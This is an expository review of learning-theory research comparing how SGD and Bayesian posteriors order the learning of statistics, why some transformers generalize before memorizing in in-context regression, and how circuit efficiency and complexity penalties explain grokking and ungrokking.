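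Trying every direction quickly becomes infeasible as the input dimension d grows. Székely and colleagues proved that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, which cover many practical methods, need about d² examples. Two-layer networks trained with SGD also needed at least about d² examples, and networks whose first layer was fixed at random values failed even with that many.

Extending results about these polynomial tests to all efficient algorithms relies on the low-degree conjecture, which holds that if such tests fail on suitably noisy and symmetric data, every efficient algorithm fails. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the general form of the conjecture with specially built random graphs. The d² requirement for polynomial tests still stands, but it is weaker evidence about all efficient algorithms than it once seemed. *Computational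 Complexity of Statistics* (2025) had already discussed other exceptions and argued that the limits of polynomial tests can still mark a "robust" threshold, which may matter more in practice than the true threshold.

A hidden direction in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers to specify, so it adds about (d − 1)/2 to λ whether it appears in the covariance or in the fourth cumulant. Suppose d = 101, a covariance spike lowers the loss by 0.1 per example, and a fourth-order spike lowers it by 0.2. Ignoring constant terms, the formula for the critical sample size predicts that the posterior starts to favor including the fourth-order spike near n = 1,900 and the covariance spike near n = 4,200. The posterior favors the higher-order structure first because it lowers the loss more for the same added complexity.

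SGD would almost certainly learn a covariance spike before a fourth-order one. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) analyzes a single neuron that sees a new example at every step. Let α be the overlap between the neuron's weights and the hidden direction, which starts at about 1/√d. Leaving out constants, α grows at rate α for a covariance spike and at rate α³ for a fourth-order spike, which is much slower when α is small. At d = 100, the overlap becomes large after about 2.3 units of time for the covariance spike and 50 for the fourth-order spike. At d = 10,000, the times are 4.6 and 5,000. The fourth-order spike also requires smaller steps, so that noise doesn't swamp its signal.

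The table compares how the number of examples grows. The figures in brackets are for d = 100 and leave out constants.

| Learner | Covariance spike | Fourth-order spike |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d (100) | d (100) |
| Low-degree polynomial tests | d (100) | d² (10,000) |
| One neuron, SGD with new examples | d log² d (2,100) | d³ (1,000,000) |

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) proves that SGD can find a non-Gaussian direction with about d² examples if the researcher tunes the objective function to the data, so the last figure is not a limit for all versions of SGD. Even so, the ratio between the two columns grows with d in training but not in the posterior. This is strong evidence that the order in which SGD learns statistics can come from the difficulty of the search, even when the evidence in the data would favor a different order.

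### How one statistic can speed up another

Bardone and Goldt found that a two-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 moved from learning Gaussian statistics to learning higher-order ones without a plateau. This suggests that higher-order structure doesn't always take d³ examples to learn, which would be impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Their proposed explanation is that the lower- and higher-order structures in real data are linked.

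In their model, each example in one class contains a random amount λ′ of a covariance direction u and a random amount ν of a fourth-order direction v. If these latent variables are independent, the neuron's overlap with v grows at the cubic rate, and learning v takes about d³ examples. If they are positively correlated, for example because ν is always the sign of λ′, the growth rate of the overlap with v gains a term proportional to the overlap with u. The neuron then learns u quickly and v along with it, and about d log² d examples are enough for both if the starting overlaps with u and v have the same sign. In wide networks, some neurons almost always meet this condition.

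They also trained a two-layer network on data with 128 dimensions. It took millions of steps to begin using higher-order structure when the latent variables were independent, but only about 10,000 when they were correlated. Making the directions u and v overlap without correlating the latent variables did not produce this speed-up.

Correlating the latent variables also gives the covariance some information about v, so the network might have learned only a second-order pattern. To check, Bardone and Goldt tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Its performance on the two kinds of data began to differ after about 10,000 steps, so by then it was using information that isn't in the covariance. Some neurons learn from the second-order signal first, which lets them use the fourth-order signal much sooner. Bardone and colleagues later proved a similar speed-up for a simple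 diffusion model.

*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks instead favor frequent patterns, which in natural data happen to be mostly low-order. The sparse grammars give this some support, since strong, repeated longer patterns removed the delay in them. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because in Bardone and Goldt's model every example in the class with hidden structure contains both directions. When the latent variables are independent, the neuron still learns the covariance direction far sooner.

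## Why do some transformers generalize first and memorize later?

Some transformers first learn a method that works on new problems, then replace it with one that works only on the problems in their training data. The training loss falls throughout. Researchers call this transient generalization, and it reverses the order in grokking, where memorization comes first.

The best-studied cases involve in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

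### Two predictors for the same data

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) sets up a problem in which both methods have exact formulas. A task is a list of eight numbers, w, drawn at random from a bell curve. The transformer reads up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is another random list of eight numbers and y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. It has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

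The researchers draw a fixed set of M tasks before training starts. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks with new inputs and new noise. The transformer practically never sees the same sequence twice, so memorizing here means storing the M tasks rather than the sequences.

One solution is ridge regression, which finds the w that best fits the pairs so far and shrinks it toward zero to allow for noise. It works for any task from the bell curve. The alternative is to average the M stored tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the pairs better.

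Suppose each task is a single slope, the fixed tasks have slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. After one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.8, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.64 and the memorizing predictor estimates 0.997. If the true slope is 1, the memorizing predictor is much closer. But if a new task has slope 0.4 and the first pair is x = 1 and y = 0.4, ridge regression estimates 0.32 and the memorizing predictor estimates 0.92.

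The memorizing predictor always has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than ridge regression. The predictor that minimizes expected squared error averages the possible answers, weighted by how probable each one is given the pairs so far. The memorizing predictor computes this average on the assumption that the task is equally likely to be any of the M, which is how the training data are generated. Ridge regression computes it on the assumption that the task could come from anywhere on the bell curve. The memorizing predictor's advantage is greatest on the first few pairs, because after many pairs there is enough data for either method to identify the task. The advantage also shrinks as M grows, since a large set of random tasks resembles the bell curve.

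### How many tasks does it take?

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps. With up to about 64 training tasks, it matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, but had a higher training loss.

They next increased the number of sequences per task, which one would expect to favor memorizing. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training did favor memorizing, but with 32,768 or more, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. They call the boundary the task-diversity threshold. It roughly doubled each time they doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. Even at the threshold, the two predictors give clearly different answers on new tasks, so the memorizing predictor's growing similarity to ridge regression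 does not fully explain the transformer's success there.

A smaller transformer was trained for four times as long to check whether the transformers just needed more training. Its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, didn't move. With up to 1,024 tasks, it approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. The step at which it came closest grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. With more than 1,024 tasks, it kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

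Transient generalization also occurs outside regression. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data where they could succeed either by using the examples in their input or by recalling information stored in their weights. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, the transformers first relied on the input and later on their weights.

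### A tradeoff that shifts during training

Carroll and colleagues tested whether the loss–complexity tradeoff could explain both the threshold and the transience. They trained a two-layer, 2.65-million-parameter transformer 24 times from the same starting parameters. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one run used a new task for every sequence. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step, so sample size and training steps increased together.

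| Number of tasks (M) | Course of training | Step with lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Straight to the memorizing predictor | 40 or earlier |
| 6–8 | Slight improvement on new tasks, then memorizing | 1,360–1,860 |
| 16–128 | Toward ridge regression, then memorizing | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | Toward ridge regression, then partway back | 24,900–29,700 |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, with no departure | 28,300 or later |

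Carroll and colleagues also compared the predictions of all 24 runs on sequences from a task that every run had in its training data. With few tasks, the predictions moved directly toward those of the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks M increased, their path bent further toward ridge regression on the way. Principal component analysis, the method used for this comparison, can produce curved paths even from random movement, so they trusted the bend only because it matched the changes in loss on new tasks.

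They explain this with the free energy formula. With very few tasks, they expect the memorizing solution to have both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so ridge regression never has the lower free energy. With an intermediate number, the memorizing solution still has the lower loss but has the higher λ, so the learner should start with ridge regression and switch later. With many tasks, the memorizing solution has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher λ, which would delay the switch beyond the end of training.

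To test this, they estimated the LLC of each transformer at the end of training, using the run with unlimited tasks to get the value for ridge regression. For small M, the estimate was below the ridge value. It rose with M and passed the ridge value around the M at which transience began, as the explanation requires.

Above M = 32, however, the estimate stopped rising. A transformer that stores 128 tasks should need more precise parameters than one that stores 32, so Carroll and colleagues did not expect this plateau. They suggest that the transformers may have learned only an approximation of the memorizing predictor. In that case, the estimates for larger M don't measure the complexity of full memorization.

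The evidence has other gaps. No transformer memorized above the threshold, so nobody could measure the memorizing solution's LLC, which should have kept them from memorizing there. The sampler had also not fully settled in the final networks trained on few tasks, and the crossing depends on the LLC estimates for those networks. The estimates also multiply the average rise in loss by 30 instead of n/log n, which is about 8 million here. They therefore cover too wide a neighborhood, as Hoogland and colleagues' estimates do.

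LLC estimates from throughout training give partial support. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimated LLC rose sharply around the time the transformer started to move away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weak or absent, possibly because a late fall in the LLC at around the same time hid it. This late fall occurred at every M and was similar to the one in Hoogland and colleagues' regression network. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly overall.

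### Predicting behavior from loss and code length

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar tradeoff into numerical predictions. They studied three kinds of task:

| Setting | What a task is | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of each type of ball | Compares the draws so far with every urn from training | Counts the draws so far and adds one to each count |
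| Linear regression | A list of weights | Compares the pairs so far with every stored list | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Recalls the labels of similar items from training | Copies the labels of similar items in the input |

They model the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight p on the memorizing one. This weight is a posterior probability that changes during training:

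log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. An ideal Bayesian would gain evidence in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network uses its data less efficiently, with the gap between its loss and its final loss shrinking as 1/N^α. The evidence gained over N steps is then proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, 100 times as many steps provide only 10 times as much evidence. The constant γ converts N^(1−α) into an effective number of examples.

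The last term penalizes complexity. K is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. It can't be calculated exactly, so it is estimated by compressing the predictor's code and any data it needs, then taking the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file includes the stored tasks, so it grows with M. A predictor's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β), and ΔK^β stands for log 2 times the difference between the two predictors' values of K^β.

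The exponent β reduces the penalty. Suppose the memorizing predictor's file takes up 50,000 bits and the generalizing predictor's takes up 5,000. With β = 1, the prior odds against memorizing would be 2^45,000 to 1, and no realistic amount of training would overcome them. With β = 0.5, the penalty is about 106 nats, or odds of e^106 to 1.

Wurgaft and colleagues calculated ΔL and K directly from the predictors and fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs. For each combination of setting, input length, task dimension and network width, they trained 11 transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the pairs of M and N and kept the rest for testing.

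Across 72 such sets of runs, the fit was very close. On average, R² was 0.97 in linear regression, agreement was 0.92 in classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. Each transformer's relative distance from the two predictors, measured on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing), had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with p. Removing any of the three fitted numbers made the fit worse.

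These impressive figures partly reflect how the test works. Over much of the range, a transformer clearly behaves like one predictor or the other, so a model that places the boundary correctly will fit most of the data. The model also leaves out the earliest training, when neither predictor describes the transformer well, and it covers only sequences from the training tasks.

### Forecasting the switch

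A harder test is to predict when a transformer will switch. The two predictors have equal weight when the loss term equals the complexity term, which happens at

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

This time should grow faster than the number of tasks. Adding tasks increases the penalty and reduces the loss gap, and the exponent 1/(1 − α) magnifies both effects. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty and halving the gap would delay the switch by a factor of 16.

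Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with balls and urns. They trained transformers for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million with 512. As predicted, the time before the transformers switched to memorizing increased faster than the number of urns. With 256 and 512 urns, they switched later than the formula predicted.

This is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' exponent of 0.47, which describes when a transformer is closest to ridge regression, whereas N* is when it is equally close to both predictors. A transformer can start to move away from ridge regression early and still take a very long time to get halfway to the other predictor.

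The successful forecasts also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a constant learning rate, the relative distance often leveled off before it reached 1, although the model predicts that a transformer will eventually memorize completely. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the prediction, so this test used a decreasing rate. But in linear regression, this worked when the learning rate first rose to its maximum over 500 steps and not when the rise took 5,000.

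When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformer's feedforward layers, which process each position separately, memorization extended to larger numbers of tasks. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which they describe as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger models. In the example with files of 50,000 and 5,000 bits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the penalty from 106 to 32. With α = 0.5, the switch would come about 11 times sooner. Their model did not predict the fall in β, because they fitted β separately at each width.

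### Two measures of complexity

Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both weigh loss against complexity, but they measure complexity differently. Carroll and colleagues estimate the LLC from trained weights, so their measure reflects how simple a solution is for a particular architecture, but they can obtain it only for solutions that a network has learned. Wurgaft and colleagues use the compressed length of a predictor's code. They can calculate this without training a network, for any number of tasks, including numbers at which no transformer memorizes. This makes forecasts possible, but a short program may be hard for a transformer to implement.

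This difference mattered in one group of classification experiments, which used 16-dimensional items. With few tasks, the two predictors had almost equal loss and code of about the same length, so the formula didn't strongly favor either one, but the transformers clearly memorized. Storing a few items was apparently much easier for them than copying a label from the input. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these cases, which improved the fit. The LLC could in principle detect such a difference because it depends on the architecture, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that measures of this kind could improve their model.

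As M grows, the compressed file keeps growing because it contains every task, but Carroll and colleagues' LLC estimate leveled off at 32 tasks. The transformers may have stored the tasks less faithfully than the file does, or the estimates may be unreliable.

Only Carroll and colleagues' explanation depends on singular learning theory. Its complexity penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of training sequences, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' penalty comes from a fixed prior that favors short programs. Their data probably can't distinguish the two penalties. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000 of a balls-and-urns run, the number of sequences rises from 64,000 to 6.4 million, but its logarithm rises by only about 40%. A fit with α, β and γ free to vary could easily absorb a change of that size. The close fit supports a tradeoff between loss and some kind of complexity, but it isn't evidence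 that λ in particular measures that complexity.

### Transience in simplified models

Two theoretical papers from 2026 find related patterns in models simple enough to analyze mathematically. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* studies texts on different topics, each with its own word frequencies. A learner can either estimate a text's word frequencies from the text so far, which works for any topic, or learn the specific topics in its training data.

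The general rule has K² parameters, where the fixed number K sets the size of the problem. Estimating them from N training tokens adds K²/(2N) to the loss per token. Each parameter contributes one half to the numerator, as in the formula λ = d/2 for regular models. With K = 100 and a million tokens, the extra loss is 0.005 per token. If the general rule improves on uniform guessing by 0.02 per token, this improvement exceeds the extra loss when there are more than 250,000 tokens.

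Under suitable conditions, the general rule is the best the learner can do for a range of corpus sizes. Within that range, the losses on familiar and new topics fall together. With still more data, the learner identifies the training topics and its loss on new ones rises. This result is closer to the Bayesian prediction than the transformer experiments are, because it concerns the amount of data rather than the number of training steps.

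*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows a model during training. The training loss always falls, but the test loss rises if there are few tasks and falls steadily if there are many. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues with kernel regression, a method that adjusts only the weights on fixed features. It concludes that in-context learning doesn't require a network to develop its own features.

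### Why does training seem never to leave the general solution?

The memorizing predictor always has the lower loss, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually switch to it from the general solution. But above the threshold, transformers reach ridge regression and appear to stay there. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons and don't choose between them.

The transformers may need more training. Suppose memorizing has a λ higher by 50. Ignoring constant terms, the formula for the critical sample size predicts a switch near 54,500 sequences if memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01, and near 7.9 million if it lowers the loss by 0.0001. If it lowers the loss by one millionth, the switch comes after about a billion sequences, but Carroll and colleagues' runs used only 154 million. The timing near the threshold counts against this explanation. With 362 tasks, the loss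 on new tasks was lowest at step 28,300, which left more than 120,000 steps in which the transformer could have moved to memorizing.

Another possibility is that the network can't store so many tasks accurately enough to do better than ridge regression. Consistent with this, smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds. But 256 tasks consist of only 2,048 numbers, and the main transformer had 2.65 million parameters. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, changing the larger transformer's width didn't affect its threshold within the range they tried, although increasing either width or depth raised the threshold of the smaller one.

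The network may also become harder to change as training continues. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the threshold is roughly where the switch would have to happen during the late fall in the LLC. If weights collapse to zero during that fall, as they did in Hoogland and colleagues' regression network, the collapse could prevent the switch, but Carroll and colleagues did not test this.

Finally, SGD may not follow the posterior. Raventós and colleagues mixed the parameters of transformers trained on different numbers of tasks. They found a large barrier of high loss between transformers trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks and one trained on unlimited tasks. Transformers trained on many tasks were in the same low-loss region as the one trained on unlimited tasks. Such a barrier could keep SGD from making a switch that the posterior makes. But these experiments checked only straight paths between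 parameters, and SGD might follow a curved path around the barrier.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that training above the threshold leads only toward the general solution. In linear regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their transformers got closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. For example, suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart. If a transformer's distance from ridge regression falls from 5 to 4 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 10 to 7, the relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Wurgaft and colleagues present their result as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, and expect that with enough training the transformers would start to move away from ridge regression.

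The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Raventós and colleagues reported that the distance from ridge regression kept falling, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same. A rising relative distance is compatible with an eventual switch but doesn't guarantee one, especially since many of their own curves leveled off early. The runs with 256 and 512 urns are stronger evidence, because they show that some transformers that still generalize after an ordinary amount of training will memorize if trained for millions of steps.

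### A race and a capacity limit

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found evidence for two separate thresholds. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a limited set of ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with a fixed probability for each move.

The transformer first based its predictions on how often each state had appeared in the sequence. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, it then learned to recognize the chain and recall its probabilities. When trained on more, it suddenly developed a copying mechanism that works for any chain, like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random start. Some runs developed the copying mechanism early, while others still had not after 50,000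 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race between memorization and the copying mechanism. More chains take longer to memorize, but the copying mechanism takes about the same time to form however many there are. Whichever gets ahead improves the predictions and reduces the gradient that reaches the other. To test this, they slowed the formation of the copying mechanism by reducing part of the gradient, and the boundary moved to about twice as many chains. When they instead sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the boundary moved to about ten times as many.

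The slowed-gradient experiment is a problem for a purely Bayesian explanation. Slowing the gradient, like changing the optimizer, did not change the loss or λ of any solution, so the posterior would weight the solutions the same way, yet training ended differently. At least in this task, a transformer can go straight to memorizing because it learns to memorize faster than to generalize, whether or not the memorizing solution is also simpler.

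Above 94 chains, the copying mechanism appeared first and memorization later replaced it. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains. A delay proportional to 1/(7,000 − number of chains)² fit well. Under this fit, the delay is 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. Gibson and colleagues infer that above about 7,000 chains the transformer would never memorize. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that each transformer had memorized gives a limit of about 5,000.

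They attribute this limit to capacity. In a stripped-down network that could memorize but not form the copying mechanism, they looked for the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being better than the general method. Removing one layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into predictions reduced this number tenfold. Adding a layer to the part that recognizes the chain made almost no difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities, not identifying the chain.

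A limit on the network's capacity would remove the conflict with the theory. The ideal memorizing predictor always has a lower loss than the general method, but the posterior covers only predictors the network can compute. If no parameter setting memorizes well enough to do better than the general method, a Bayesian learner would also stay with the general method.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a different prediction because it compares the ideal predictors and doesn't account for how much the network can store. The switching time in the formula becomes infinite only as the loss gap disappears, so a transformer trained on 10,000 chains would eventually memorize. Very long training runs with slightly fewer and slightly more than 7,000 chains could help decide between the two predictions. For linear regression, no one has shown that a capacity limit sets in at the few hundred tasks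 where Carroll and colleagues' transformers stopped memorizing.

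## How can grokking fit, when memorization comes first?

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples first and learns to answer new ones only much later, the reverse of what the regression transformers did. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic.

One table covered division modulo 97, in which results wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. The transformer was trained on half of the entries and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an unrelated symbol that carried no information about its size or digits. The transformer fitted the training entries in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the hidden entries barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step one million.

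Smaller training sets delayed generalization. In a table of permutations of five objects, when 25% to 30% of the entries were used for training, removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by about five to eight. Fitting the training entries still took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With large training sets, accuracy on the training and hidden entries rose together.

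### The rule behind the table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once. Each circle has its own frequency k, and adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of the way around.

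For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) on each circle and adds the results. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle. A wrong answer can score close to 1 on one circle, but not on all of them. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost one full turn. If the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, the same answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5 in total.

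Nanda and colleagues divided training into three stages. The network memorized the training pairs by epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then built the circular algorithm until epoch 9,400, while its loss on new pairs stayed high. Finally, it removed the remaining memorized answers, and its loss on new pairs dropped only then. The network had therefore built most of the algorithm before the apparently sudden improvement.

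### Falling complexity at equal loss

The memorized solution and the general rule both fit the training data almost perfectly, and the rule seems much simpler than a list of thousands of answers. If the rule also has the smaller λ, complexity falls when the network groks. Carroll and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss, which the basic loss–complexity tradeoff does not account for.

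At equal loss, the posterior favors the smaller λ from the start, apart from the constant terms, so a Bayesian learner would have no reason to memorize first. But the training loss never quite reaches zero, and Nanda and colleagues observed that with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, the loss settles at a slightly lower value for the rule than for memorization. The rule then has both lower loss and lower complexity, which makes it slightly harder to explain why memorization comes first.

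Unlike in the regression experiments, the training set is also fixed, so the posterior doesn't change during training.

### A cost for every stored example

The order looks different if we compare networks trained on different amounts of data. Nanda and colleagues argue, in an appendix they call speculative, that memorizing becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the complexity of the rule stays constant. Memorizing must therefore be simpler below some dataset size, and the rule simpler above it.

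Suppose that both solutions reach zero training loss, that memorizing adds 0.5 to λ for each example, and that the rule has λ = 300 however many examples there are. These values are only illustrative. The complexity penalty is λ log n:

| Training examples | λ of memorizing | λ of the rule | Penalty for memorizing | Penalty for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 300 | 856 | 1,711 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 1,919 | 1,919 |
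| 1,200 | 600 | 300 | 4,254 | 2,127 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 12,010 | 2,402 |

Memorizing is preferred below 600 examples, and the rule is preferred above that. As the dataset grows, the λ of the preferred solution rises from near zero to 300 and then stays there. Since λ never falls, the simpler solution does come first when solutions are ordered by sample size.

More data has the opposite effect in the regression experiments. There, the number of tasks to store stays fixed as sequences accumulate, whereas each new example in modular arithmetic adds to what the model must memorize.

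Letting λ grow with n goes beyond what Watanabe's formula covers. In the formula, λ belongs to a fixed solution and describes the population loss around it. A network that has memorized 500 pairs gets most other pairs wrong, so its population loss is high, and it has to change to fit a 501st. "Memorizing" therefore refers to a different region of parameter space for each training set, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the free energy of that region is 0.5n log n.

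The terms that the formula treats as bounded could also grow with each stored example. If they added 1 per example to the free energy of memorizing, the crossing would move from 600 examples to about 450. The argument therefore supports the existence of a crossing much better than any particular location for it.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* avoids part of this problem by fixing the dataset and comparing solutions on its training loss landscape. It explicitly does not treat sample size as training time. It uses λ to rank solutions that fit the data, and treats the timing of SGD's moves between them as a separate question.

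### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed a testable theory of such a crossing in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They measured complexity by the size of the weights instead of λ.

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Even when it answers every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss by increasing the correct logit's lead over the others. With 113 possible answers and equal scores for all the wrong ones, a lead of 10 gives a loss of about 0.005 and a lead of 15 gives about 0.00003. Larger weights usually produce larger leads.

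Weight decay works against this. Varma and colleagues treat training as minimizing

average loss + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. They call an internal mechanism a circuit, and they call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. If a network contains both a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one, it can lower the total by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the other. Training therefore continues to change the network after its training accuracy is perfect.

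On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking:

- one circuit generalizes and another only memorizes;
- the generalizing circuit is more efficient;
- the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables. Gradient descent adjusted only how much each table contributed. Each contribution was the product of two numbers, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, so a contribution with a smaller starting value grew more slowly. With all three conditions in place, the test loss fell after a delay. It never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables grew at the same speed. The simulation shows that slow learning produces the delay, but the researchers built in the slow learning themselves.

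The argument that the rule is more efficient depends on dataset size. A circuit that implements the rule already gives the right answer to a new example, so it doesn't need to change. A memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example, and on average it then needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. With fewer than about five examples, memorizing should require very little norm. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should therefore be equally efficient.

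This resembles the 600-example calculation, but the penalty is a different quantity. Multiplying the training objective by n gives n times the loss plus (nα/2)‖w‖². In Bayesian terms, the second term corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centered on zero that narrows as n grows. It depends on how far the weights are from zero, whereas λ depends on how precisely the network must set them. Evidence for circuit efficiency therefore supports the claim that memorizing carries a penalty that grows with the data, but it doesn't show that λ measures that penalty.

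### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113. They first measured the efficiency of each solution separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find, so that these networks could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to make them rely almost entirely on the rule, and checked that the circular algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size as the dataset grew, but the networks that used the rule did not. The memorizing networks varied widely, and a few were more efficient than networks that used the rule.

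The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule can lose it if training continues on a dataset below the critical size, where memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues, who call this ungrokking, trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset remained perfect.

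This is strong evidence for the theory. The researchers only removed examples, so the result differs from the common case in which networks forget old skills when they train on new data. The drop was sharp, and it happened at the same dataset size across a range of weight decay strengths. The theory predicts this because the strength of the decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the threshold again didn't depend on weight decay.

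Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs from random starting weights, with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples. In at least six runs, accuracy on new pairs rose late in training and ended at a middling level, 83% in one case. They call this semi-grokking. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, because training could also settle on just one of the circuits.

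Other runs stayed at intermediate test accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. With 1,532 examples, one network reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that it found a more efficient version of the rule that took longer to learn.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that started from random weights needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70% accuracy. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to that accuracy only when trained on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. In a related comparison on small datasets, every network that started with the rule ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights. The randomly initialized networks had therefore not found the best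 solution available, so we can't tell which solution the objective favors from where training ends alone.

### What later work found

Varma and colleagues say their explanation is incomplete because it depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, which would make grokking without weight decay slower but still possible.

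Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that grokking doesn't require weight decay or shrinking weights. They trained a network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on arithmetic modulo 107. Given 20% of the pairs and no help from the first network, the second failed to generalize even after 30,000 iterations. When it also learned from the first network's probabilities, it generalized quickly, with or without weight decay, and its weight norm kept increasing.

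An increasing norm is a problem for any theory that requires the weights to shrink. It's less of a problem for circuit efficiency, which concerns the norm needed for logits of a given size, because the norm and the logits can grow together. The first network's probabilities also gave the second network information that the labels did not contain. The experiment therefore shows that the amount of data a network needs depends on the training signal, but it doesn't show which solution is more efficient when the network has only the labels.

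Grokking also occurs in models with no circuits of this kind. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found it in linear regression, Gaussian processes (a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples) and Bayesian neural networks. They suggest that it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This makes a complexity-based explanation more plausible but doesn't favor any particular measure of complexity.

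The complexity of the rule varies more than the illustrative figure of 300 suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms and simple feedforward networks used far more frequencies than transformers.

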